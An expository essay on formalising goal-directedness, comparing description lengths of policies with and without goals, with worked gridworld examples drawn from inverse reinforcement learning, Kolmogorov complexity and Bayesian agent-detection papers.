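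For some tasks, the reward cannot be much shorter than the policy. Suppose a clerk has to answer each of 1,000 code words with one of four signals, and somebody chose the correct signals at random. The clerk's policy takes 2,000 bits to describe. A reward for correct signals also takes 2,000 bits, because it has to specify which signals are correct. The instruction "give the right answer" is shorter, but it is only enough for someone who already has the codebook. A reward also saves almost nothing when the policy is already very short, as with "always go up".

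### The zero reward and the early repairs

Inverse reinforcement learning faced a version of the triviality objection from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use the term "degeneracy" for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The most trivial is the reward function that is zero everywhere, which, like the constant utility function discussed earlier, fits every policy.

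Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards belong to the set. Number the moves separately in each state so that the policy's own move is always a₁. As The Gradient presents their result, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other move a,

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R is the list of rewards for the states, P_a is the table of probabilities of going from each state to each other state under move a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R gives the policy's expected discounted reward from each state onwards. The condition therefore means that the policy's move leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other move would. When R = 0, the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which is always true.

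To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that makes the alternatives clearly worse. In each state they took the gap between the value of the policy's move and the value of the next best move, and they maximised the sum of the gaps. The zero reward has no gaps, so it scores nothing. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the method also needs a cap on the size of the rewards. Slides from Brown University (2024) show the cap alongside a further penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. Altogether the method maximises

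Σₛ gap(s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, with |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The penalty is a crude count of bits. Specifying which single cell of the 100-cell grid carries a reward takes about 7 bits, and specifying which 50 cells do takes about 96, before giving any of the amounts. The count is crude because the penalty depends on the size of the numbers and not on their pattern. A reward of half a point everywhere is easy to describe but is penalized in all 100 cells, while the penalty for a hundred tiny, arbitrary numbers is very small. Someone also has to choose λ, and if it is too large, the zero reward scores best again.

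Maximising the gap favours the contrived reward R_π, which gives a point for each move that matches the policy. R_π produces a gap of a full point in every cell, and few ordinary goals produce one that large everywhere. On the open grid, for example, two moves often approach the target equally well, so the gap is zero. Ng and Russell avoid R_π because they attach rewards only to states. If they had attached rewards to moves as well, R_π would have had a total gap of 100 and a penalty of 100λ, beating the zero reward for any λ below 1. The restriction to states and the penalty are therefore the main safeguards against contrived answers.

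Abbeel and Ng instead restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features that the designer has chosen. In their driving simulator, the 15 features recorded the car's lane, or the side on which it had left the road, and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The inferred reward gave collisions a weight of about −0.08 for a "nice" style and +0.23 for a "nasty" style that involved hitting as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights mostly make intuitive sense but that their theory does not guarantee this. They also point out that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, the method can express any reward. This would include R_π, so the choice of features matters in the same way as the choice of target variables.

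Abbeel and Ng showed that an algorithm can imitate an expert without recovering the expert's true reward. Their algorithm looks for a policy that accumulates about the same discounted total of each feature as the expert does. If the totals are close enough, the two policies score almost equally under every reward that is a weighted sum of those features, including the expert's, provided the weights are not too large. The result can be a mixture of several policies, with one drawn at random at the start. Each policy may be best for a different reward, so the imitator can perform about as well as the expert without identifying any single reward as the expert's.

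Ramachandran and Amir handle the ambiguity by combining prior knowledge about rewards with evidence from the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over rewards. A prior that halved a reward's probability with each extra bit of description would make the implicit penalty on complicated rewards explicit.

### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Much ambiguity remains even after excluding the zero reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but this is harmless because it only changes the units.

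Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing how it ranks policies. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The system gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over an infinite run, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and this is the same for every policy. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* attribute the result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

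Suppose the walker gets one point for reaching its target, and the shaping potential Φ is minus the distance to the target. If the discount factor γ is 1, shaping adds a point for each step closer and takes one away for each step back. The walker's best routes stay the same, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it wants to be at the target or likes getting closer to it. Both rewards have short descriptions. Φ could also be a hundred arbitrary numbers, and the reward would then take hundreds or thousands of bits to describe while favouring the same policies. A measure based on the shortest description is unaffected by the long versions, so shaping only slightly weakens a claim about how goal-directed the walker is. It is a stronger objection to a claim about which goal the walker has.

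*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward inferred under one transition rule is not guaranteed to transfer robustly to another, even if the two rules are almost the same.

The wall on the grid shows how this happens. Suppose the inferred reward attaches to cells and moves, and includes shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 in one cell and zero elsewhere. Going up into that cell earns a bonus of 900 and leaving it brings a penalty of 1,000, so the shaping doesn't change the best policy in the original grid. Now put a wall just below the cell. The reward for going up still includes the bonus, but the walker stays where it is and can collect the bonus again. A planner using this reward will have the walker bump into the wall forever, whereas under its true reward the walker would go round the wall.

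The same paper proves a similar result for the discount factor, which applies to any method that cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. If the factor changes from γ₁ to γ₂, the shaping no longer cancels, and each arrival in a state s′ adds a leftover reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), where Φ is the potential. With factors of 0.90 and 0.89 and a potential of 10,000, the leftover is 100 points per visit. Preferring rewards with short descriptions would help, since large potentials take more bits to state, but it would not fully protect against this, because specifying one cell and a potential of about 1,000 takes fewer than 20 bits.

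A third source of ambiguity is that the observer may have seen too few environments. If a walker goes down a corridor with a single exit, it may want to reach the exit, a cell just beyond it, or a cell halfway along that it had to pass through. Building a wall and watching where the walker goes next can rule out some of these possibilities. All of this assumes that the observer knows which planner the system uses, and the ambiguity is much worse if the observer doesn't.

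### What Markov rewards cannot express

Most of this literature uses Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. It also gives efficient algorithms that, for a given task and environment, find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the impossibility results are counterexamples and do not establish in general which tasks a Markov reward can express.

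One of the counterexamples works like the two junctions earlier. A guest passes two trays of cakes and may take a cake from either tray or from neither, but not from both. Any Markov reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal makes taking both optimal too. A Markov reward can meet the weaker requirement that all three acceptable policies score better than taking both, for example if the guest loses a point for each cake. But a guest who maximises this reward will never take a cake.

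These results matter more for description length than for whether a reward can fit a single deterministic policy, since a contrived reward always can. A goal that is short in ordinary language may need a longer description as a Markov reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example involving risk. A system first receives 0 or 1 point by chance, and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. Suppose that the two chance results are equally likely and that the goal is a high average total with low variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of whatever came first gives exactly 1 every time. If each unit of variance lowers a policy's score by more than 2 points, the second policy is better, but the system can follow it only if it remembers the first result. The goal "high average, low variance" has a short description, but a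 Markov reward can favour this policy only if the state includes the first result.

Goals with a hard limit cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that keeps the expected number of accidents below some figure. It prefers a slow plan that meets the limit to a fast plan that breaks it. Now suppose the company will toss a coin, using a third, extremely safe plan on heads and either the slow or the fast plan on tails. If both options now meet the limit on average, the company prefers the one with the fast plan. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a worked case of such a reversal. The reversal violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so no utility function over outcomes fits these preferences. A search confined to utility functions would therefore miss the company's goal, even though it takes only one sentence to state.

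## Measuring how much a goal shortens the description of behaviour

The simplest way to turn these comparisons into a measure is to subtract the full cost of describing a policy through a goal from the cost of describing it without one:

gain(π) = L₀(π) − min [K(U) + K(planner) + residual].

L₀(π) is the length of the shortest description of π that doesn't mention a goal, and the minimum runs over all pairs of a utility function and a planner. The gain is positive if including a goal shortens the description and negative if it lengthens it. Applying either description may require a map of the environment, but we first assume that this map adds no bits.

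The search has to cover planners as well as utility functions, because the goal that fits best depends on the planner. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on agents with limited knowledge, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. If the planner is optimal, "it wants to end up in the trap" explains the flight better than "it wants sugar". The sugar goal might fit better with a planner that allows for how little wasps know about traps, but that planner takes more bits to describe.

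The formula needs no special rule against U_π, the contrived utility function built from π itself. Describing U_π takes about as many bits as using it saves, and describing the planner takes more bits, so the gain is negative for a hundred random arrows on the ten-by-ten grid.

### Counting bits on the grid

Now suppose a walker takes a shortest route to row 3, column 7 from wherever it is. Naming the goal cell takes about 6.6 bits, while the table of arrows takes 200 bits.

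In the 18 other cells of the goal's row and column, only one move leads closer to the goal, so the residual there is zero. In each of the remaining 81 cells, one vertical and one horizontal move lead closer, so a planner that is indifferent between shortest routes leaves one bit to specify. The arrow in the goal cell takes 2 bits, since no move is better than another there. With the roughly 7 bits needed to name the goal, the total is about 90 bits, so the goal saves 110 bits before counting the description of the planner. Such a saving is very unlikely to arise by chance, because fewer than one in 10³³ of all possible tables lead to some goal cell by a shortest route from everywhere.

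If the walker always closes the vertical gap first, a planner with the same tie-breaking rule removes the 81 bits, and a default arrow for the goal cell removes the other 2. That leaves 6.6 bits and the planner. The rule doesn't help if the walker breaks each tie arbitrarily, because the 81 bits then describe choices that the goal doesn't determine.

Suppose the walker makes some mistakes, so its arrows differ from the planner's in 5 of the 100 cells. Listing the five cells and their wrong arrows takes about 34 bits, and stating that there are five errors takes about 7 more. Adding the goal cell still keeps the total under 50 bits, not counting the description of the planner. If all 100 arrows are random, about 75 will disagree with the planner for a typical goal, and the list of corrections will be as long as the table.

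The length of the planner depends on the programming language. Suppose it is 500 bits. On the ten-by-ten grid, the planner and goal together then take 507 bits, far more than the table's 200. But on a grid with n rows and n columns, the table takes 2n² bits, while naming the goal cell takes only 2 log₂ n. The planner and goal together become shorter than the table at 16 by 16, where they take 508 bits and the table takes 512. For the walker with arbitrary ties, this happens only at 22 by 22. Even on an enormous grid, using the goal shortens that walker's description by no more than about half, because nearly every cell still needs one bit.

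### A shorter rule without a planner

So far the goal has been compared only with a table of arrows, which is a weak baseline. The walker that closes the vertical gap first also follows a simple rule, which is to reduce the row gap and then the column gap. The rule uses the same two coordinates as the goal, but following it doesn't involve predicting the effects of moves or comparing routes. If the rule takes 50 bits plus the coordinates, it is 450 bits shorter than the goal and planner on an open grid of any size. The gain from using the goal is therefore −450 bits, so this walker, like the thermostat, can be described by a goal but doesn't need to be.

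Walls change the comparison. In a maze the gap rule often sends the walker into a wall, and the description needs a list of corrections. If the rule is wrong in a fifth of the cells, the corrections cost about 1.04 bits per cell. A planner that searches the map needs no corrections. (It doesn't need a tie-breaking rule either if the maze has exactly one route between any two cells.) The lengths in bits are then:

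| Size | Table of arrows | Goal and planner | Gap rule, open grid | Gap rule with corrections, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 200 | 507 | 57 | 161 |
| 16 by 16 | 512 | 508 | 58 | 324 |
| 21 by 21 | 882 | 509 | 59 | 517 |
| 100 by 100 | 20,000 | 513 | 63 | 10,452 |

The figures of 500 bits, 50 bits and one fifth are invented. Other figures would move the crossing points, but the list of corrections would still grow with the maze while the planner stayed the same length.

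There may be a better rule for mazes, but "keep your left hand on the wall" doesn't describe a walker that goes straight to the goal. The rule is very short, and in a maze with one route between any two cells it eventually takes the walker through every cell, including the goal, though it leads into dead ends on the way.

The saving in the maze also depends on treating the map as given. In a maze with one route between any two cells, the walker's arrows point through every passage, so anyone who has the policy can redraw the maze. Nearly all the information in the policy is therefore about the walls, and describing the policy without the map takes about as many bits as describing the maze, more than 16,000 for most mazes of 100 by 100 cells.

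*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines the conditional complexity K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. For the maze walker, K(π) is more than 16,000 bits, while K(π|map) is at most about 513 bits.

### Why the goal cannot beat the shortest program

The formula asks for the best description without a goal, and neither a table nor the gap rule need be the best. The obvious ideal is the shortest program that outputs π, of length K(π). But "run this planner on U in this environment" is itself a program that outputs π, so

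K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(environment) + K(planner) + c,

where the constant c covers the few instructions that join the parts together. If the planner gets some moves wrong, one adds the residual to the right-hand side and the inequality still holds. So a description through a goal can never be shorter than the shortest program by more than c bits. Making the map free doesn't help, because the same argument applies when both sides receive the map as input.

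Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the same fact when they argue that K(π) is close to a lower limit on the complexity of any planner and reward that together produce π. Applying a planner to a reward is a simple operation, and they expect the code for it to be short in any reasonable programming language.

The gain also has a lower bound. The contrived reward R_π and its short-sighted planner reproduce π in K(π) bits plus another constant, c′, so the best goal-based description is at most c′ bits longer than the shortest program. If L₀(π) is K(π), the gain of every deterministic policy lies between −c′ and c, whether the policy solves mazes, plays chess or consists of random arrows. The ideal version of the measure therefore gives every policy the same score up to a constant, which is the triviality objection again. On a small grid, the constants might be large enough for the scores to differ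 noticeably, but the differences would depend on the programming language.

Suppose a 50,000-byte program trains a chess-playing network with a billion bytes of parameters, and 100 bytes of the program check for checkmate. Training takes a year, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the network's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, provided that any random numbers used in training also come from a short program. A description that includes the goal is almost a billion bytes shorter than the list of parameters, but it is no shorter than the shortest program, which may well contain the goal too.

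Excluding programs that contain a goal from the comparison would require a test for whether a program contains a goal, which is roughly what the measure was meant to provide.

### Three ways around the bound

One solution is to restrict the rival to a class of descriptions that cannot include a planner. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with devices, which they describe by input-output rules, and MacDermott and colleagues' rival is a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes several ratios. In one, the numerator is the probability of getting π by drawing a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, and the denominator is the probability of getting π by drawing a policy at random. On the ten-by-ten grid, the denominator is 2⁻²⁰⁰ for every deterministic policy, so the base-2 logarithm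 of the ratio is the number of bits that the reward-based method saves over the table of arrows.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the class. If it contains only tables, any regularity in behaviour counts towards goal-directedness. On a large grid, a walker that always goes up would count as strongly goal-directed, because "it wants to be as high as possible" together with a planner is much shorter than a table. But the rule "always go up" is also much shorter than a table, so the walker no longer counts as strongly goal-directed if the class includes short rules. If the class contains all programs, the bound applies again. The measure needs a class between only tables and all programs, but the bound doesn't determine which one.

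Another way is to count computing time as well, for example by adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length of a program. A brute-force search through 2ⁿ possibilities then adds about n bits, as much as storing the answer. Suppose a lock has 40 switches and a mechanism that is short to describe, but the only way to find the right setting is to try them all. A policy that opens the lock at once can store the setting, which takes 40 bits, or work it out beforehand by simulating about a trillion settings, which adds about 40 bits for time. The goal "open the lock" takes only a few bits to state, and checking whether the lock is open takes little time. Describing the policy by its goal therefore saves close to 40 bits.

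This penalty favours goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve. It makes little difference in the maze, because searching 10,000 cells adds only about 13 bits.

The penalty for running time also has to apply to the direct description of the policy but not to the planner in the goal's description. If both are penalised, "run the planner on U" has the same penalised length in each, and the goal can't shorten the description by more than a constant. One possible justification for treating them differently is that an observer who ascribes a goal can sometimes skip the search. Someone who knows that a chess program is very strong can predict, without working out a single move, that it will beat a beginner. But this predicts only the result, so it isn't a complete description of the policy.

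The remaining way is to replace the complexity of π with that of the simplest policy that achieves at least as much expected utility. Complexity that doesn't serve the goal then no longer counts towards goal-directedness. On an open grid, a walker that breaks ties arbitrarily needs a long table, but the gap rule reaches the goal just as fast, so the 81 extra bits are excluded. Under U_π, any other policy that does as well as π differs from it only in situations that never arise. Describing U_π takes about as many bits as describing π, so there is again no gain. In a maze, much depends on the utility function. A walker that keeps a hand on the wall does as well as one that takes the shortest route if utility depends only on arriving, but not if it also depends on the number of steps.

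The bound still partly applies to this comparison. The ideal planner's own policy does at least as well as π, and its complexity is at most K(U) + K(environment) + K(planner) + c. Even if the planner's length isn't counted, the gain can exceed that length by at most a constant. Exceeding this limit requires a penalty for computing time or a setting in which no program can plan perfectly. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence starts from this comparison and has a version for each case.

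### Goals that stay short as the world grows

The crossing points in the maze depended on invented constants, but the rates of growth did not. Some alignment researchers have therefore suggested comparing the length of the goal with the size of the environment. They look at a design that produces a policy for every environment, not just at one policy in one environment.

A table of arrows needs a new entry for every cell added to the maze, but a reward of 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else works in a maze of any size, because a short procedure can find the exit on the map. If a reward function assigns a different value to every cell with no pattern, describing it takes about as many bits as describing a table, because the system's goal can only be stated by listing the value of each cell.

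Examining designs also distinguishes systems that behave identically in one environment. Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches through possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If they make the same moves, they have the same policy, so any measure based on K(π) gives them the same score. If someone changes the winning condition, the searching program can still win once it has the new rule, while the table keeps giving the old moves.

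A short description that works in every environment is not enough to make a system goal-directed. "Always choose action A" is as short as a policy can be in any environment, but a system that follows it does nothing to ensure it can keep choosing A. One possible reply is that the system's "goal" concerns only its own output, but this again raises the question of which target variables a utility function may include.

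The growth comparison also helps distinguish having a goal from pursuing it hard. A quantilizer ranks its options by some measure and picks at random from the top fraction q. Describing a quantilizer takes hardly more bits than describing a maximiser with the same ranking. They differ almost entirely in the residual, the bits still needed to identify their choices once the ranking is known. Suppose there are 1,024 options and q is 1/64. Without the ranking, identifying a choice takes 10 bits. With it, the maximiser's choice takes none (if there are no ties) and the quantilizer's takes 4, because 16 options remain. In general, the goal saves log₂(1/q) bits for each of the quantilizer's choices, and this saving falls to zero as q rises to 1.

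### Short descriptions of outcomes

A result with a very similar name concerns a different quantity. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising an expected description length. The description is of the outcome, not of the policy. With finitely many outcomes x and any positive number α, the proof takes three steps:

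1. Turn the utilities into probabilities by setting P(x) = 2^(αU(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(αU(x)) over all outcomes.
2. In the best code for these probabilities, outcome x takes log₂(1/P(x)) = log₂ Z − αU(x) bits.
3. Averaged over the outcomes that a policy π brings about, the length is log₂ Z − α × (expected utility of π), so the policy with the highest expected utility gives the shortest average description.

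On the ten-by-ten grid, let the outcome be the walker's final cell, with a utility of 1 for the goal cell and 0 for the others. If α is 10, the code uses about 0.13 bits for the goal cell and about 10.13 for every other cell. The outcome therefore takes 10 fewer bits to describe if the walker reaches its goal than if it ends anywhere else. Wentworth illustrates this with an example from Flint's *Ground of Optimization*, in which a pile of timber becomes a house. If the code gives short codewords to worlds that contain houses, the finished house takes fewer bits to describe than the timber did.

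The average length is also the sum of the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits needed because the code fits P and not the actual distribution of outcomes. If the entropy is fixed, maximising utility means making the actual distribution as close as possible to P. A commenter on the post points out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference contains the same expression.

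The equivalence doesn't answer the triviality objection, because it holds for every utility function and the sum leaves out the bits needed to describe the code. The code for U_π has short codewords for whatever π does, just as a code could use the letter "F" to stand for a whole picture.

Commenters also questioned whether the bits measure what one would call optimisation. The commenter localdeity imagines a world that takes 100 bits to describe, in which someone likes all states except a random quarter. Moving from "any state" to "a state this person likes" saves only about 0.4 bits, however much the person hates the rest. johnswentworth regards this as an advantage, because such preferences are easy to satisfy and because the size of a difference in utility is meaningful only relative to other differences in the same function. In another of localdeity's examples, one person wants ten heavy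 rocks on the bottom row of a set of shelves and another wants them on the top row. The two targets are equally small, so they take the same number of bits, but the second requires much more lifting. The reply is that energy spent on lifting can't be used for anything else, so a full count would have to include the rest of the world. That seems right, but it makes the number of bits for the shelves alone a poor guide to how much work a goal takes.

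### Policy complexity as a load on memory

Psychologists use "policy complexity" for yet another quantity, the mutual information between states and actions:

I = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log₂(π(a|s) / P(a)).

P(s) is how often the system is in state s, and P(a) is how often it takes action a overall. The sum is the average number of bits an action reveals about the state. It is zero for a system that behaves the same way in every state. The idea is that a policy that responds to fewer differences between states is easier to remember, which may help explain why people tend to repeat actions they have often taken, even when the situation has changed.

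A low value of I doesn't imply a short description. Suppose the walker heads for row 3, column 7, closing the vertical gap first, goes up when it is in the goal cell, and is equally often in every cell. Its table contains 71 arrows up, 20 down, 6 right and 3 left, and I is about 1.2 bits. Shuffling these hundred arrows at random over the grid doesn't change I. But the original table follows from the movement rule and the goal's two coordinates, while most of the shuffled tables take more than 100 bits to describe and don't lead the walker to any particular cell.

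## Weighing the goal hypothesis against a rival by Bayes' rule

Since probabilities convert into code lengths, one can also compare the goal hypothesis with its rival by how probable each makes the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives a probability that the system is pursuing a goal.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applied the rule to worlds like the Game of Life. He wanted to state preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, precisely enough to apply to a purely physical world where nobody has marked which patterns are agents. For a pattern s of cells at some time step and a utility function U over the world's history, he writes

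P(U | s) = P(s | U) P(U) / P(s).

P(s | U) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise U would have picked the pattern s. P(U) is smaller for functions that take more bits to describe, which counts against functions tailored to s. For a given U, the probabilities of all possible patterns must add up to 1, so a goal that many patterns serve equally well gives little probability to each. Increasing entropy is such a goal, so we needn't conclude that everything has it.

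Oesterheld has no separate class of systems without goals, so constant utility functions are supposed to get most of the probability when a pattern is meaningless. They are a weak rival to the goal hypothesis. Suppose a block of 900 cells is entirely white. A constant function makes all 2⁹⁰⁰ patterns equally likely, so describing the block with it takes 900 bits, while describing it with the goal "these cells should be white" might take 50. The block would almost certainly count as having the goal of being white, although "all white" describes it just as well without a goal. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

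### A mixture of devices and a mixture of goals

Orseau and colleagues give the goal a better rival. Their observer sees a system's inputs and outputs and considers two mixtures. A mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities that many different models assign to the same behaviour. One mixture covers devices, which map what has happened so far directly to the next action. The other covers utility functions, each combined with a planner:

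M_d = Σ w_d P(actions | device d), and M_g = Σ w_U P(actions | utility function U).

The weights in each mixture add up to 1. The observer starts by giving "device" and "agent" a probability of one half each, so after seeing the actions

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The goal code is b = log₂(M_g / M_d) bits shorter than the device code, and P(agent) = 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵇ). A saving of 3 bits gives a probability of 8/9, and a saving of 10 bits gives more than 0.999. If the device code is shorter, b is negative and the probability falls below one half.

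The planner is epsilon-greedy, and the observer doesn't know its error rate ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely. The average has a simple closed form. Suppose there are A possible actions, of which b_k are best at step k, and that the system makes m mistakes in T steps. Then

P(actions | U) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/(T choose m) × Π 1/b_k × Π 1/(A − b_k),

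where the first product runs over the steps with a best action and the second over the mistakes. Each factor corresponds to part of a message. The first part says how many mistakes there were, from 0 to T. The second says at which steps they happened, and the products say which action the system took wherever there was a choice. With four actions and one best action at each step, a single mistake in ten steps adds 3.3 bits for its position and 1.6 bits for which of the three wrong moves it was.

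### Ten steps towards a balloon

In the experiments, the system moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, and each has a weight of 1/4. A device reacts to its last action and to the cell in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. This makes 24 contexts and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The device mixture also allows for random behaviour. For a context that comes up n times, with the four actions taken n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, it gives the probability

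3! n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

and multiplies these over the contexts.

Suppose the magenta balloon is eleven cells to the right of a walker, in the same row, with nothing in between. The walker is already moving right and takes ten more steps in that direction. Each is the single best step towards the balloon. Before each step, the cell in front is empty and the last action was "right", so all ten steps fall in the same context.

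The magenta goal has weight 1/4, and making no mistakes in ten steps has probability 1/11, so the probability under the goal hypothesis is 1/44. The other balloons add almost nothing if they lie in other directions. The probability under the device hypothesis is 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286, because there are 286 ways of dividing ten steps among four actions and the mixture gives them equal probability. The odds in favour of "agent" are therefore 286/44 = 6.5, a probability of about 0.87. The goal description is 5.5 bits long and the device description 8.2.

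This result seems wrong for something that merely walks straight. Both codes must specify one of four possibilities, a balloon or a direction, which adds the same length to each, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat errors. Under the goal code, one kind of action is expected to dominate, with an unknown error rate. Under the device code, ten steps to the right are no more likely than any other division of the steps, such as three right, three left, two up and two down. If we instead let the device have one usual action per context and an unknown error rate, it also assigns the observed steps a probability of 1/44, and the probability of "agent" drops to one half.

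More straight steps make this worse. With the original codes, the odds for "agent" after T straight steps are (T + 2)(T + 3)/24, or about 438 to 1 after a hundred steps. With the matched codes, the odds correctly stay even however long the walk is, because walking straight and heading for the balloon predict the same steps. The predictions would differ if a wall blocked the row. The list of goals also affects the odds. With forty balloons, only one of which lies ahead, the likelihood under the goal hypothesis falls to 1/440 and the probability of "agent" to 0.39, even with the original codes.

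### The gridworld routes

Orseau and colleagues chose six routes and calculated how well each mixture predicted them. They report natural logarithms, which the table converts to bits.

| Route | Device code | Goal code | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | device, by 28 |
| Following walls | 29 | 66 | device, by 37 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | goal, by 10 |
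| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 121 | 104 | goal, by 17 |
| Changing target on the way | 93 | 44 | goal, by 49 |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 | device, by 4 |

Most of the verdicts match common sense. The roundabout route is the most interesting success, because it took 66 steps when 36 were enough. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and the goal still predicts enough of the moves to make up for the mistakes. For the circles, the goal code is longer than the 50 bits needed to list the moves at 2 bits each.

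The wall-follower is a less clear case. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say it wants to avoid walls, but argue that a simple rule for turning at a wall makes that goal unnecessary. They may be right, but their calculation didn't include a comparison of the two explanations, since avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

For the route that changed target, they used a goal mixture that allows switching. At step t, the mixture assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to dropping the current goal and drawing a new one. With a single fixed goal, the route takes 133 bits, 40 more than the device code, but allowing switches reverses the result in favor of the goal hypothesis. This does not make every route look goal-directed, because explaining every step by a new goal takes more bits than listing the steps. Naming a new balloon takes 2 bits and encoding the switch takes at least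 1 more, while encoding a move directly takes only 2.

The formula assigns random behaviour a probability of 0.92 of coming from a device, although neither code is shorter than a plain list, which takes 200 bits. It allows only two options, so it favours the less bad description. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

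These are toy results, and the experimenters steered the system themselves instead of testing an independently operating agent or device. The results also don't test the triviality objection, because none of the four candidate goals was a contrived utility function.

### When the devices include planners

In principle, Orseau and colleagues would let the devices be all programs, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. One of those programs is an interpreter that takes a goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" cannot exceed about 2ᶜ, however long one watches. This is the earlier bound on K(π) in probabilistic form.

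Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening it with a speed prior, a version of the earlier penalty for computing time. Here too, the penalty for planning applies only to the devices. They recognize that this could make everything look like an agent, so they propose squaring the weight of a goal of ℓ(U) bits, from 2^(−ℓ(U)) to 2^(−2ℓ(U)).

Consider a policy made of a hundred random arrows on the ten-by-ten grid. A table of the arrows takes 200 bits, and suppose the speed prior adds a 10-bit penalty for running it. The contrived utility function also takes about 200 bits but has no time penalty. Without the repair, the "agent" hypothesis is favored by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, even though the policy has no discernible purpose. The repair raises the penalty for the goal to 400 bits, so the device hypothesis is favored by 190. The repair has little effect on the goal "reach row 3, column 7",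 whose penalty rises only from 7 bits to 14.

But the repair also penalises real goals that are complicated. If a goal takes 150 bits to describe and the best device takes 210, the goal is favoured by 60 bits before squaring, but the device is favoured by 90 afterwards. A goal is now favoured only if its description is less than half as long as its rival's. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two as an example, without deriving it, and don't use it in their experiments.

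### Rival hypotheses or two descriptions?

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) questions whether one should weigh the two descriptions against each other at all. It argues that explaining a robot by its internal mechanism and explaining it by its goals and beliefs are different kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, not "two competing hypotheses". For example, describing a chess program as trying to win doesn't deny that it runs on its code.

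In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) combine the goal and the beliefs in one object, an imagined environment that includes a success signal. A policy is optimal if it maximises the chance that success happens at least once. Every system is optimal for some such environment, possibly a trivial one. They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. They doubt that one can separate agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

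The result agrees with what contrived utility functions already showed. It also shows that a random policy can be uniquely best if we compare a system only with others that have the same limits. For example, a driver who can't remember how many junctions he has passed may do best by tossing a coin at each.

This criticism seems right about the phrase "probability that the system is an agent". Both descriptions can be true at once, so a higher probability for one doesn't require a lower probability for the other. The criticism is weaker against the comparison of code lengths. There, the equal priors can stand for a one-bit prefix that indicates which code follows, and b is then the number of bits the goal code saves. The proof that every system has an interpretation doesn't limit the length of that interpretation, so it doesn't show that the saving is the same for every system.

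In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (partially observed Markov decision processes), Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's internal states can stand for beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and whether its actions fit those beliefs and a goal. Their method also avoids comparing predictions. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' test, it requires access to the system's internals.

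### Counting the rewards behind a policy

Xu and Rivera return to behaviour and apply much the same comparison to whole policies. The idea first appeared in a post by Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, which starts from the triviality objection and asks how large a share of all reward functions favours a policy. The measure is the ratio mentioned earlier,

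G(π) = P(π | draw a random reward, then an optimal policy for it) / P(π | draw a random policy).

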